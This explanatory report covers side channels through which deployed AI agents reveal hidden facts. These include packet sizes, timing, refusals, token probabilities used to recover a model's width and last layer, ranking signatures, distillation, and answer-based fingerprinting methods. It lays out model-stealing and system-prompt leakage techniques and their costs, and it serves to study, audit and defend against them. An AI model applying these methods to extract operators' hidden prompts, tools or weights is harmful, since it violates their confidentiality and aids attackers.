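# Side channels through which deployed AI agents reveal their architecture and tools

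## What a deployed agent hides and who can observe it

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to carry out a task. The tools let it look up records, browse websites, run code or send messages. Companies sell agents that answer customers, fill in forms and write software, and many keep secret which model does the work, what instructions it received or which tools it can call. Outsiders can recover some of this through side channels, which are observable by-products of a system's operation from which someone can infer hidden facts. The term comes from cryptography. Attackers there recovered secret keys from a device's power consumption, electromagnetic emissions or timing, according to a Microsoft post about its own research on chatbot traffic. With agents, the by-products include the length of a pause, the pattern of refusals, the place where the agent clicks and the size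 of an encrypted packet.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer tells a shop's support agent that a parcel never arrived and asks for a refund. The message goes first to the harness, the software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tool calls and returns the results. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and model together. Outsiders also see only the combined behaviour and must work out which part comes from the model.

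The harness builds one long text for the model. Near the top is the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions. It comes before the user's messages and is usually not shown to the user. A shop might use it to set a refund limit. Anthropic's sample test for a support agent, for example, requires an identity check, a refund of at most 100 and a confirmation message. The text also contains a tool schema for each tool, which describes the tool's name, purpose and arguments. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* gives refunds for lost orders as an example of a tool. It explains that the schemas go into the system message, so the operator's rules and the list of tools are close together in the input. The hidden context is everything the model receives that the user is not shown, including retrieved documents such as the order record.

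The model reads all this and writes its reply in tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one of those tokens. Some interfaces report these token probabilities, usually as logarithms. Because the model produces tokens one at a time, many products stream the reply to the screen as it is generated.

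In the refund case, the model's first output is probably a tool call, a structured request with the name of a tool and its arguments. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer's code or Anthropic's servers run the operation, and the model receives only the schema and the result, never the code behind a tool the developer wrote. Here the harness looks up the order, perhaps checks the parcel carrier's tracking service, appends the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model writes a reply to the customer, who may see only a pause followed by three sentences. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent, Bolin (2026) notes that a single turn could include hundreds of tool calls.

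The hidden context also describes only part of the shop's systems. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that their code already knows, so a refund tool that follows this advice may take no order number because the code supplies it. Someone who recovered all of the hidden context would still not know how the refund system checks a claim.

### What operators keep back

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agent products, using public information and correspondence with their developers. It lists 23 as fully closed. The other seven publish their harness or agent framework.

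Operators commonly withhold the model's identity and size, as well as the system prompt and its policies, such as what the agent may promise, which subjects it must avoid and when it should hand over to a person. The tools matter because they limit what a hijacked agent could do. Routing is the rule by which an operator or its supplier sends requests to one model or another. Staufer and colleagues report that HubSpot's Breeze agents select their model automatically. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a deceptive form of routing, in which a provider, a reseller or a compromised router silently serves a different model under the advertised name. With routing, more than one model may run an agent even within a single conversation.

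Some of this is neglect rather than secrecy. Staufer and colleagues found no information for 227 of the 1,350 facts they looked for, but missing documentation does not prove that anyone meant to hide something. The developers of the underlying models have also become less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that their average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

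### Five observers

The user sees replies, refusals, error messages and delays, and can ask again. How much more they see depends on the product. Ten of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index show detailed traces of their actions along with their reasoning, so the tools they call are hardly hidden from the user. Six show a summary of their reasoning without detailed tool traces.

A website or tool provider that the agent contacts sees a different part of the agent's activity. The parcel carrier in the example receives a tracking request but none of the conversation. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) analyse such a service, which cannot question the model directly but controls what it sends back and can record what the agent does next. A website learns more when the agent operates a browser. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) consider a site owner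 whose page contains a script that logs clicks, scrolls, keypresses and the intervals between them. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) combines such in-page behaviour with the timing of requests, the set-up of the encrypted connection and the web headers in each request.

Someone watching the network sees encrypted packets. Microsoft's examples of such observers are a state acting at the internet provider, a person on the same local network, and a person on the same Wi-Fi router. Encryption hides the words, but without compression the encrypted text is as long as the original plus a constant (some ciphers round the length up to a fixed block). A streamed reply therefore exposes the size of each piece as it arrives. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) assume an observer who sees only the time, size and direction of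 each packet. Tool use adds patterns to this traffic. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, show that a web search produces one burst of traffic for retrieval and another for the summary, while an image generator produces a wait and then a large transfer.

What an observer can see depends on which part of the network they can reach. Zhang and colleagues study the link between user and agent. In their experiments with teams of agents, Pouryousef and colleagues study the link between the agents and the model. A stranger on the customer's Wi-Fi would not see that link if the harness runs in a data centre.

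Another customer on the same servers can observe only the speed of their own replies, not the victim's traffic. Model providers store the processed beginning of a prompt and reuse it when a later request begins in exactly the same way, which shortens the wait. Bolin describes how OpenAI's engineers arrange Codex's prompts to benefit from this. If a provider shares the store between customers, one customer's waiting time can depend on what another customer sent earlier. Microsoft cites 2024 work by Zheng and colleagues that exploited such differences. A provider can close this channel by keeping each customer's store separate.

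An auditor with paid access has no special privileges, but has a budget for repeated queries and can run known models for comparison. Wang and colleagues describe a well-placed auditor who runs a coding agent's harness on their own machine. This auditor can keep the configuration constant and log every tool call, result and changed file, but cannot see the model's weights or the provider's routing. The auditor can also see token probabilities if the interface returns them.

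An attacker can hold several of these positions at once, for instance by paying for access and running a website. The last column of the table lists what someone might infer from each channel under favourable conditions.

| Channel | Observer | Fact it can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities | Auditor, where the interface returns them | Model's identity; its hidden dimension, a measure of its width |
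| Wording of answers and choices between options | User, auditor, tool provider | Model's identity |
| Refusals | User, auditor | Policies; parts of the hidden context |
| Error messages and tool-call formats | User, auditor, tool provider | Tools, harness, sometimes the model's supplier |
| Clicks, edits and order of tool calls | Website, auditor | Model and harness |
| Reply and action times | User, website, auditor | Model's identity; changes in routing |
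| Effects of a shared store on reply times | Another customer | Whether someone else sent the same text |
| Packet sizes and times | Network observer | Model, agent product, type of task |
| Connection set-up and web headers | Website | Client software, sometimes the product's name |

### Inference, disclosure and theft

Direct disclosure occurs when a system states the hidden fact itself, for instance in a reply or an identifier. One experiment in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) produced both direct disclosure and a side-channel leak. A model guarding a secret string often refused harmless requests that happened to contain a fragment of the string, and complied otherwise. This difference in refusals is a side channel because it carries information about the secret even if no reply contains it. In some replies, the model also directly disclosed that a secret existed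 by mentioning it to explain the refusal.

Disclosures vary in reliability, so they are not always better evidence than inference. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signs its web requests, and websites can verify the signature. A model's statement of its own name is much less reliable, because Yan and colleagues found that models often get it wrong. Headers can also mislead. Six products in Staufer and colleagues' index send headers that resemble those of an ordinary Chrome browser.

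Fingerprinting means identifying a model or harness from characteristic features of its behaviour. In closed-set identification, the observer assumes the target is on a list of known candidates and picks the best match. Open-set identification also requires recognising when the target is not on the list, which is closer to what an observer faces when new models keep appearing. Identifying an "agent" can mean identifying either a whole product or the model inside it, and a method that does one well may fail at the other. *FP-Agent* (2026) distinguishes seven browsing agents, each a product with its own harness, whereas Lugoloobi and colleagues hold the harness fixed and distinguish the models inside it.

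Model stealing means recovering a model's parameters or copying its behaviour through queries, for example by distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs so that it behaves similarly. It yields more than fingerprinting, which reveals only the model's name and does not provide its weights or a way to run it.

### Who wants the information

Attackers want these details for reconnaissance, which means learning about a target in order to attack it. The most common attack in this literature is prompt injection, in which text placed in an agent's input makes it follow someone else's instructions. Lugoloobi and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows the model can choose known attacks that work on it, or start an automated search for a new one much closer to success. Yan and colleagues add that a shop could show false promotions to agents while showing human visitors the honest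 page.

A customer who pays for a particular model through a reseller has reason to check that the reseller is using it. Wang and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from identifying an unknown model, because the customer starts with a claim, which the check can support, contradict or leave undecided. Even a result that supports the claim is only evidence about the model's behaviour and does not prove that the provider runs the exact weights it advertised.

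Defenders use the same methods on agents that visit their websites or run inside their networks, including agents that attackers control. *FP-Agent* aims to give website operators finer controls over visiting agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) covers agents that employees run without approval. It describes traffic analysis as a limited way to find them, because it needs a capture point and trained classifiers, gives only a probable answer, and cannot identify the program or person responsible. A company that manages the computers can watch for simpler signs, such as a program that looks up a model provider's address and then opens a command line.

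### When reconnaissance matters

A leak can be real and still make no difference to anyone's security. Four questions separate the leaks that matter to an attacker from the rest, and the evidence in later sections has to answer them:

1. Does the observer learn the fact reliably?
2. Was the fact neither public already nor easy to guess?
3. Does an attacker who has the fact succeed more often than one who lacks it?
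4. Do real attackers seek the fact and use it?

The reliability of fingerprinting depends on conditions that a headline accuracy figure may not reflect. Choosing among 14 known models in one harness is easier than fingerprinting an unfamiliar product, and Lugoloobi and colleagues found that their fingerprints did not transfer between harnesses.

Many supposedly hidden facts about an agent can be guessed or looked up without any measurement. Most agents in Staufer and colleagues' index run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a guess at the family will often be right, though the exact version is harder to guess. The index also records that HubSpot's Breeze supports only OpenAI models. Some system instructions are public too, and an attacker gains nothing by extracting text that anyone can download. Bolin explains that Codex's instructions for each model are in a public code repository.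 *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a web page of the University of California, San Francisco, lists OpenAI's published rules next to third-party collections of system instructions that may have leaked.

A fair test of whether knowing an agent's model helps an attacker would give informed and uninformed attackers the same number of attempts and compare their attack success rates, the share of attempts that reach the attack's stated goal. With three dominant model families, an uninformed attacker can try attacks suited to each. Knowing the model then saves attempts, which matters most where a failed attempt raises an alarm. Studies of model identification tend not to measure attack success. Yan and colleagues place later exploitation outside their scope, and the site owner in Lugoloobi and colleagues' study identifies the model but doesn't attack it.

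Evidence about real attackers comes from incident reports, server logs and honeypots, which are decoy systems that record what attackers do. These sources overrepresent noisy methods, such as scanning with thousands of requests, because those methods leave records. An agent's operator could find no trace of an attacker who copies packets from a Wi-Fi network or reads the logs of a website the attacker owns.

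## What token probabilities reveal in theory and in a test on commercial models

Some interfaces return token probabilities, which developers use to judge how sure a model was of an answer. The probabilities also reveal the model's width, which can be calculated from them with basic linear algebra. In 2024 researchers confirmed this on five commercial models, with the owner's permission.

### Why outputs expose the width

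A language model condenses the text it receives, p, into a list of h numbers, the hidden state g(p). The length of this list, h, is the hidden dimension. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary and h columns. The product contains one logit, or raw score, per token:

logits = W · g(p)

A function named softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

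A language model's vocabulary is much larger than its hidden state. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Meta's LLaMA models, which have 32,000 tokens and hidden dimensions between 4,096 and 8,192. Such a model computes tens of thousands of scores from a few thousand numbers, so the scores cannot all vary independently.

For example, a toy model might have four tokens, h = 2, and a matrix W with rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). A hidden state (a, b) then produces the logits (a, b, a + b, a − b).

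| Hidden state | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The bottom row of logits is 0.8 times the top row plus 0.4 times the middle row. The row for any other prompt would also be a weighted sum of the top two. Someone who saw only the logits would notice that two rows are enough to build all the others and conclude that the model has two hidden dimensions.

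Carlini and colleagues state this as a lemma. Place n logit vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix Q. The rank of Q is the largest number of its columns of which none is a mixture of the others. The lemma has two parts:

- h is always at least as large as the rank of Q.
- h equals the rank of Q if W has rank h and the n hidden states behind the columns also have rank h.

The proof is that Q is the product of W and the matrix of hidden states, and a product cannot have a higher rank than either factor. The conditions in the second part fail if the observer collects fewer than h vectors or if the model never uses some of its dimensions. The setting is also idealised because it assumes an interface that returns every logit.

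Real models round their arithmetic, so a vector that should be an exact mixture of others is slightly off. Carlini and colleagues therefore looked for a sharp drop in size between the directions that carry real variation and those that carry only rounding error, and counted the directions before the drop to estimate the model's width. They tested this on six open models with published widths, and for five of them the count was right or off by one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they counted 757 instead of 768, and found that this was because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

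Commercial interfaces usually report log probabilities instead of logits. This hides no relevant information, because for any one prompt the two differ only by a constant that is the same for every token. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) proves that the probabilities also lie in an h-dimensional space, under suitable definitions of addition and scaling.

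The same vectors also reveal most of W, but not all of it. In the toy model, doubling every entry of W and halving every hidden state would leave the logits unchanged. Carlini and colleagues therefore recover W only up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) shows how to reduce this ambiguity to a rotation. Modern models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the last layer, so the hidden states lie on a sphere and the logits lie on a stretched sphere, or ellipsoid, whose shape determines W up to a rotation. The rotation cannot be recovered, because rotating W and the hidden states together changes no output.

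### The 2024 test

Carlini and colleagues knew of no production interface that returned complete logit vectors. OpenAI's interface reported log probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let developers set a "logit bias", a number added to the scores of chosen tokens to make them more or less likely. The team showed that they could reconstruct full vectors by combining many of these restricted outputs.

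They then tested five OpenAI models, the only production models they could get permission to test in advance. Google's PaLM-2 had the same weakness, but they do not report extracting anything from it.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
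| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. It asked the researchers not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo, which was still in service. The researchers extracted the last layers of ada and babbage for less than $20 in total, and OpenAI helped them check the result. After allowing for the unknown h × h matrix, the typical error per entry was below 0.001. The researchers did not extract the last layers of the other three models, to protect the weights, and they deleted the data they had collected.

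The owner's confirmation makes this unusually strong evidence, since most inferences about closed models are never checked against the facts. The evidence is out of date, though, because the team warned every service it knew to be vulnerable, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of the security of hosted models, also records that providers restricted log probabilities and logit bias after the 2024 results. According to *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026), the specific queries used in the attack no longer work on major models.

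OpenAI has also withdrawn the models or set dates for shutting them down. It withdrew ada and babbage on 4 January 2024. The forum post *Deprecation notice* gives 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for babbage-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* gives the same date for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106.

### A second team with different advice

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta found the same weakness at the same time. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo and counted between 4,600 and 4,650 independent directions in them. They estimated a width of about 4,096, reasoning that corrupted outputs can only raise the count and that designers traditionally choose powers of two.

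The point about corrupted outputs is sound, but the appeal to powers of two is weaker because some models have other widths. The confirmed width of babbage-002 is 1,536, and LLaMA models come in widths of 5,120 and 6,656. OpenAI's confirmation does not settle the matter, because it concerned unpublished numbers for other versions. The team inferred that the model has about 7 billion active parameters, the usual size for models of that width. They added that the total could be much higher if the model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts.

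A model's outputs lie in an h-dimensional space called its image. The images of two different models hardly overlap, so a customer could use one complete output vector to tell which of several candidate models produced it. In a test on Pythia-70m, a small open model with published snapshots from its training, an output from one snapshot matched that snapshot's image but not the images of the snapshots immediately before and after it.

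An auditor could also use the image to classify unannounced updates. If the image changes completely, the provider has probably retrained the whole model. If the outputs change but the image stays the same, the provider has changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. An auditor who could see an agent's token probabilities might therefore learn that the operator had edited the system prompt, but not what the prompt contained.

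Finlayson and colleagues concluded in 2024 that providers did not need to change their practice. They argued that knowing a model's width does not let a competitor fully recover its last layer or build a better model. Their methods only make known threats, such as copying a model or reconstructing its hidden prompt, more efficient. The methods also give customers a way to catch unannounced changes.

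The two teams hardly disagree about the width. Carlini and colleagues also saw no immediate practical consequence of learning the last layer. The argument about efficiency is harder to accept, since cost often decides whether an attack is practical. By the 2024 paper's estimate for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, someone who already had the image would need about 800 requests for each further complete output, instead of 25,000. Some of the same researchers later studied attempts to recover hidden prompts from log probabilities, in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025). Providers that withdrew log probabilities therefore had hidden prompts to protect as well as the width.

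### Rankings instead of probabilities

A provider could hide the probabilities and return only the order of the tokens, from most to least likely, but the order alone still reveals a lot. In the toy model, tokens 1, 3 and 4 have the logits a, a + b and a − b, so token 1 always ranks between the other two. Ignoring ties, this model can produce only eight of the 24 possible orders of four tokens.

*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) builds on this restriction. In its small example, with seven tokens and a hidden width of three, only 352 of the 5,040 token orders are possible. This share shrinks faster than exponentially as the width grows, at least when the vocabulary is two or more times as large as the width. Almost certainly, then, no other model could produce a complete ranking taken from one large model, so a model's set of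 possible rankings works as a signature.

If someone posts what they say are the leaked weights of a closed model, and the official interface returns rankings, anyone can check whether the posted W could have produced them. If it could not, the file is not the model behind the interface. The check can detect very small changes in the weights. The team took 100 rankings from a snapshot of Pythia-70m and then trained the model for one more step, which moved no weight by more than about 0.0001. The updated model could not have produced any of the 100 rankings. Retraining a stolen model even slightly therefore erases the signature.

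An older signature used the ellipsoid described above. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta acknowledge that this signature is hard to forge but that the difficulty grows only polynomially, which falls far short of cryptographic security. The 2026 paper proves a stronger result, that finding a matrix that can produce a given set of rankings is NP-hard. No efficient method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

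The proof starts from models with two hidden dimensions. As the hidden state turns through half a circle, the token ranking changes by swapping neighbouring tokens, and each pair swaps exactly once. Some lists of swaps obey these rules even though no arrangement of points in the plane produces them. Mathematicians already knew that deciding whether a given list is achievable is NP-hard. A fast method for forging signatures would also decide that question, so forging is at least as hard.

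"Unforgeable" is a strong word for this result, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case and nobody knows how hard the typical case is. The theorem also covers only forging weights and leaves open whether someone could fake a single plausible ranking. The practical test was small, with 128 tokens and 64 dimensions. Attempts to fit a new matrix to more than 50 rankings generally failed. Three of five attempts succeeded with 48 rankings, but none of the three forged matrices could produce any of 2,000 further rankings from the original.

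A provider that returns complete token rankings instead of probabilities still reveals the model's width and an approximate copy of its last layer, because tokens whose scores rise and fall together also move up and down the ranking together. The copy is much too coarse to forge the signature, but it undermines the assumption that hiding probabilities is enough to protect the weights.

A shorter list solves this problem. The top 370 tokens were enough to rule out a near twin of Pythia-70m, trained on slightly different data, in half of the 100 test rankings. The list had to reach about 16,000 tokens before the approximate copy of the last layer was closer to the original than the twin's last layer was. Between those lengths, a list can identify the model without giving away its last layer. The team found a similar pattern in Olmo 3 8B, a larger open model. In the one ranking they tried, they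 needed 2,481 tokens to distinguish it from its instruction-tuned version. They suggest setting the list's length to the model's width, which would protect the weights but reveal the width.

### Ways to hide the numbers

Boyle and colleagues also found, while designing a defence, that how a model ranks its possible next tokens reveals its hidden dimension. They replaced the logits of Mistral-7B, an open model, with random numbers sorted into the same order, and could still recover the hidden dimension.

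That experiment was one of several failed attempts to hide the width with noise. Adding the same fixed noise to every output does not help, because it does not disturb the pattern across prompts. Fresh noise on each request fails against an observer who repeats the request and averages the answers. Multiplying each score by a random factor damaged the model's output and left the width readable. Noise protects the weights better than the width. In Khilar's toy model, 64 dimensions wide, even noise as large as the logits left the width exactly recoverable, while the error in the recovered last layer grew in proportion to the noise.

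Boyle and colleagues compute the noise from the hidden state with a secret key. The same prompt always gets the same noise, so an attacker can't average it away, and different prompts get unrelated noise. Before adding the noise, they reshape the scores without changing their order, which makes the noise less likely to swap the ranking of two tokens. They report that this withstood every attack they tried while output quality stayed high. The defense is designed to stop outsiders from measuring the width, not to protect everything that probabilities reveal.

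Carlini and colleagues discuss simpler options. A provider can remove logit bias, or refuse requests that combine it with log probabilities, which would make their attack about ten times as expensive. It can also pad the last layer with meaningless dimensions, which the team used to make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide. They also suggest replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens, but the 2026 work on rankings by Finlayson and colleagues weakens that idea by showing that a ban list exposes the ranking indirectly. The more reliable restrictions also hinder honest developers, who use logit bias to keep a model's output within a required form, for example, and auditors, who find log probabilities useful.

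### What commercial interfaces returned in 2026

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, which appeared in October 2025, identified OpenAI as the only known major commercial provider that still gave access to log probabilities, and only for a handful of models. By June 2026, Finlayson and colleagues described such access as increasingly rare.

OpenAI has withdrawn log probabilities model by model. In October 2026 its reference page still documented them for up to 20 tokens at each position, along with logit bias, and warned that support varies between models. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, does not support log probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the option from any request in which the model reasons before it answers. Developers cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, but they can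 in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so the guide does not rule out log probabilities from those three.

A documented option does not always work. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a spring 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, developers reported that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned a log probability for the chosen token when reasoning was off. Requests for two or more alternatives produced server errors on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, although one developer later got a request for 20 to work on GPT-5.4.

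Twenty tokens are far too few for the ranking signature, which needed hundreds on a tiny model and thousands on Olmo. It is less clear whether anyone could still measure the width of a current OpenAI model. The 2026 experiments used open models or toy models, so they do not establish what an outsider could extract from GPT-6 Luna.

With deployed agents, the people who could learn the most from token probabilities mostly cannot see them. A developer who calls a model directly can request log probabilities, but has usually named the model in the request and wants to know only whether the answer really comes from it. A customer using a shop's support agent does not know which model it runs on and normally sees no probabilities, because the harness passes on only the text. The customer has to work from the agent's answers instead.

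### What stayed hidden

The 2024 test recovered one layer, the last, from each of two models. For scale, the last layer of Olmo 3 8B has 100,352 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 411 million numbers, roughly a twentieth of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover earlier layers, because those are not simple multiplications.

Khilar argues that better technique would not remove this obstacle, because different lower layers can produce identical outputs. In one toy model, 1,792 of the 2,048 numbers in a hidden matrix could change without affecting the outputs. Adding two neurons that cancelled each other out also widened an internal layer without changing any output. Khilar, an independent researcher, demonstrated this only on very small networks and leaves a proof for realistic models as an open problem.

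Neither 2024 team obtained a system prompt, a tool schema or any detail of a harness. They studied models in isolation, and the mathematics concerns only the model's last step. If a shop added or removed its agent's refund tool, or moved the agent to a different harness, the model's width would stay the same. Research on reconstructing hidden prompts shows that token probabilities can carry information about an agent's instructions, but it relies on different methods and on access that few agents give their users.

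### Copying by distillation

A model's last layer is of little use for copying its abilities. Distillation works better and needs only the text of the model's replies. Companies also routinely use it to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models in breach of its terms. It says they generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported the accusation as Anthropic's. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and its totals measure how much they collected, not how much their models improved.

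The number of requests is similar to that in the 2024 test, in which extracting ada's last layer took fewer than 20 million queries. Those queries were only a few tokens long and cost $4 in total. They recovered the layer almost exactly, but one layer cannot answer a question by itself, whereas distillation produces a working model that imitates the original imperfectly. Carlini and colleagues left open whether their attack adds any danger beyond that of distillation, and providers have since restricted the features it depended on. Removing log probabilities takes useful training data away from anyone distilling the model, but distillation remains possible as long as customers receive text. The distilled copy can have any architecture, so making one does not reveal the original's width.

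## Controlled tests that identify a model from its answers

A customer who cannot see token probabilities can still compare answers. The published tests of this idea share a design. Researchers question known models and store each model's answers, or statistics about them, as a reference. They then question a target model and look for the reference that fits its answers best. Because they already know which model the target is, they can check whether the match is correct.

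Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, uses a scoring rule simple enough to follow by hand. Each question calls for a one-word answer, and a model's reference is a count of how often it gave each word. Every answer from the target adds this amount to a candidate's score:

log [(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)]

Here n is how often the candidate gave that answer, N is how often it answered the question, and V is one more than the number of different answers from all the models. The 0.1 prevents a single unfamiliar answer from ruling a candidate out. Suppose model A gave a certain word five times out of six and model B never did. If the target gives that word, the evidence favours A over B by 5.1 to 0.1, or 51 to 1. The candidate with the highest total score over many questions is the best match for the target.

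### Why models answer differently

Every copy of a model has the same weights, and each developer trains those weights with its own text, example answers and rules about what to refuse, so models differ partly in their wording. Bhardwaj and Mishra (2025), in *Invisible Traces*, trained a classifier on models' replies to ordinary requests. It identified the source model correctly 71% of the time from one reply and about 79% from eight.

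Models also have stable preferences. Parikh found that most models give the same few answers to everyday questions, but a model that departs from the consensus tends to do so again. For 14 models, the favourite answers matched those from weeks or months earlier on 89% of questions. Even supposedly random output has a pattern. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) asked models for random sequences of two symbols. At most steps, one symbol was at least twice as probable as the other.

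*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looks for facts obscure enough that models disagree about them, but familiar enough that each model repeats the same answer, right or wrong. Nearly all models agree on common facts, and a model's answers about very obscure ones change from one attempt to the next. Four models reproduced their own earlier answers to the selected questions 84% to 93% of the time, while other models matched those answers only 44% to 79% of the time.

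Asking a model its name works much worse than these tests. In *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024), only one of 42 models gave its exact version. Several named another company's model, usually because their developers had trained them on that model's outputs. An operator can also put a false name in the system prompt. Bhardwaj and Mishra automated persistent questioning about the model's name and got the right answer 31.6% of the time. A wrong name can still help identify a model that gives it consistently. For example, one small Phi-3 model called itself GPT-4, while larger Phi-3 models correctly answered Phi.

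### LLMmap and its re-runs

Pasquini and colleagues wanted to identify the model inside an application without knowing the application's settings. They simulated many applications using their 42 model versions, varying the system prompt, the sampling randomness, and whether the application added retrieved documents or told the model to reason step by step. They trained the classifier on half of these settings and tested it on the other half, with no system prompt appearing in both.

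LLMmap identified the correct model version 95.3% of the time with eight interactions and 90% with three. Using more than eight brought no improvement. It was least accurate on Meta's Llama 3 70B, which it confused with close relatives such as another company's fine-tuned version.

Later teams got lower figures. Bhardwaj and Mishra followed the same approach with 60 new system prompts and measured about 75%. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) reports 36.6% with 27 newer models as candidates. Part of that drop comes from the references, which the team collected under a single general system prompt. With references from many system prompts and only 12 candidates, LLMmap reached 57.4%. Both teams were presenting a rival method and may not have tuned LLMmap as carefully as their own. Still, LLMmap seems to reach 95% only under conditions close to those of the original test.

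### Three methods from 2026

AdaptPrint addresses two problems with fixed questions, one of which is that applications filter them out. When Li and colleagues ran LLMmap's eight questions through common filters, one filter flagged three as prompt injection and another flagged four as attempts to bypass safety rules. A filter for off-topic requests rejected 133 of 144 combinations of question and application. AdaptPrint instead uses ordinary questions about the application's subject, and the same filter rejected three of 54.

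The other problem is that a long system prompt changes the answers. AdaptPrint therefore gives the candidate models the target's reply as context and compares how they continue from it. A long reply shapes what comes next more than hidden instructions do, and models tend to assign the highest probability to their own text. The team tested 12 target models under 18 system prompts. With six messages to each target, AdaptPrint picked the right model out of 27 in 80.6% of cases and ranked it in the top three in 90.3%. With only two messages, it was right 56% to 66% of the time.

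Parikh's test covers 94 models, including recent ones such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Without a system prompt, it identified the exact model 92.5% of the time from 40 one-word answers and 98.4% of the time from 96. Adding one sentence of instructions lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points, and a real support agent's instructions are much longer. These accuracies are therefore not directly comparable with the 80.6% that Li and colleagues obtained with AdaptPrint under detailed instructions for particular services.

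KBF tests only whether a service is running the model it advertises. The auditor first asks the genuine model the same questions again to see how often it disagrees with its own stored answers, then calculates a cautious upper limit on that rate. KBF reports a mismatch if the service disagrees with the stored answers so often that the genuine model, even at that limit, would have less than a 5% chance of doing the same.

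Fang and colleagues tested 16 commercial models, using 105 to 681 questions for each. KBF caught all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper than the advertised model or in the same price tier. It raised no false alarms in 16 tests of genuine models. Sixteen tests could not rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 17%, but the team repeated the exercise in September 2026 with new questions for 28 models and again found no false alarms. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67.

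KBF missed 13 of 85 substitutions by a more expensive model. Ten of the misses involved GPT-4.1-nano, a small model whose own answers were inconsistent on 7.3% of its 109 questions. For a test this short and noisy, the upper limit for disagreement was 15.3%. The flagship models' answers differed from GPT-4.1-nano's on only 17% to 21% of the questions, often too close to that limit to count as a mismatch. A stronger model can answer most of the questions a weaker one can, so it is harder to detect with this test.

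### A perfect rule that failed on new pairs

All these figures depend on how the researchers separated development from testing. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026) shows how much this separation can matter. Many interfaces report the number of tokens in the prompt with each answer. If two models split text into tokens the same way and differ only by a fixed hidden prefix, their counts should differ by the same amount for every text.

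Chen's score is the share of texts for which the difference between two models' token counts takes its most common value. For example, if one model's counts for four texts are 10, 14, 22 and 31 and another's are 13, 17, 25 and 36, the differences are 3, 3, 3 and 5, and the score is 0.75. Chen wanted to know whether a high score means that two models belong to the same family.

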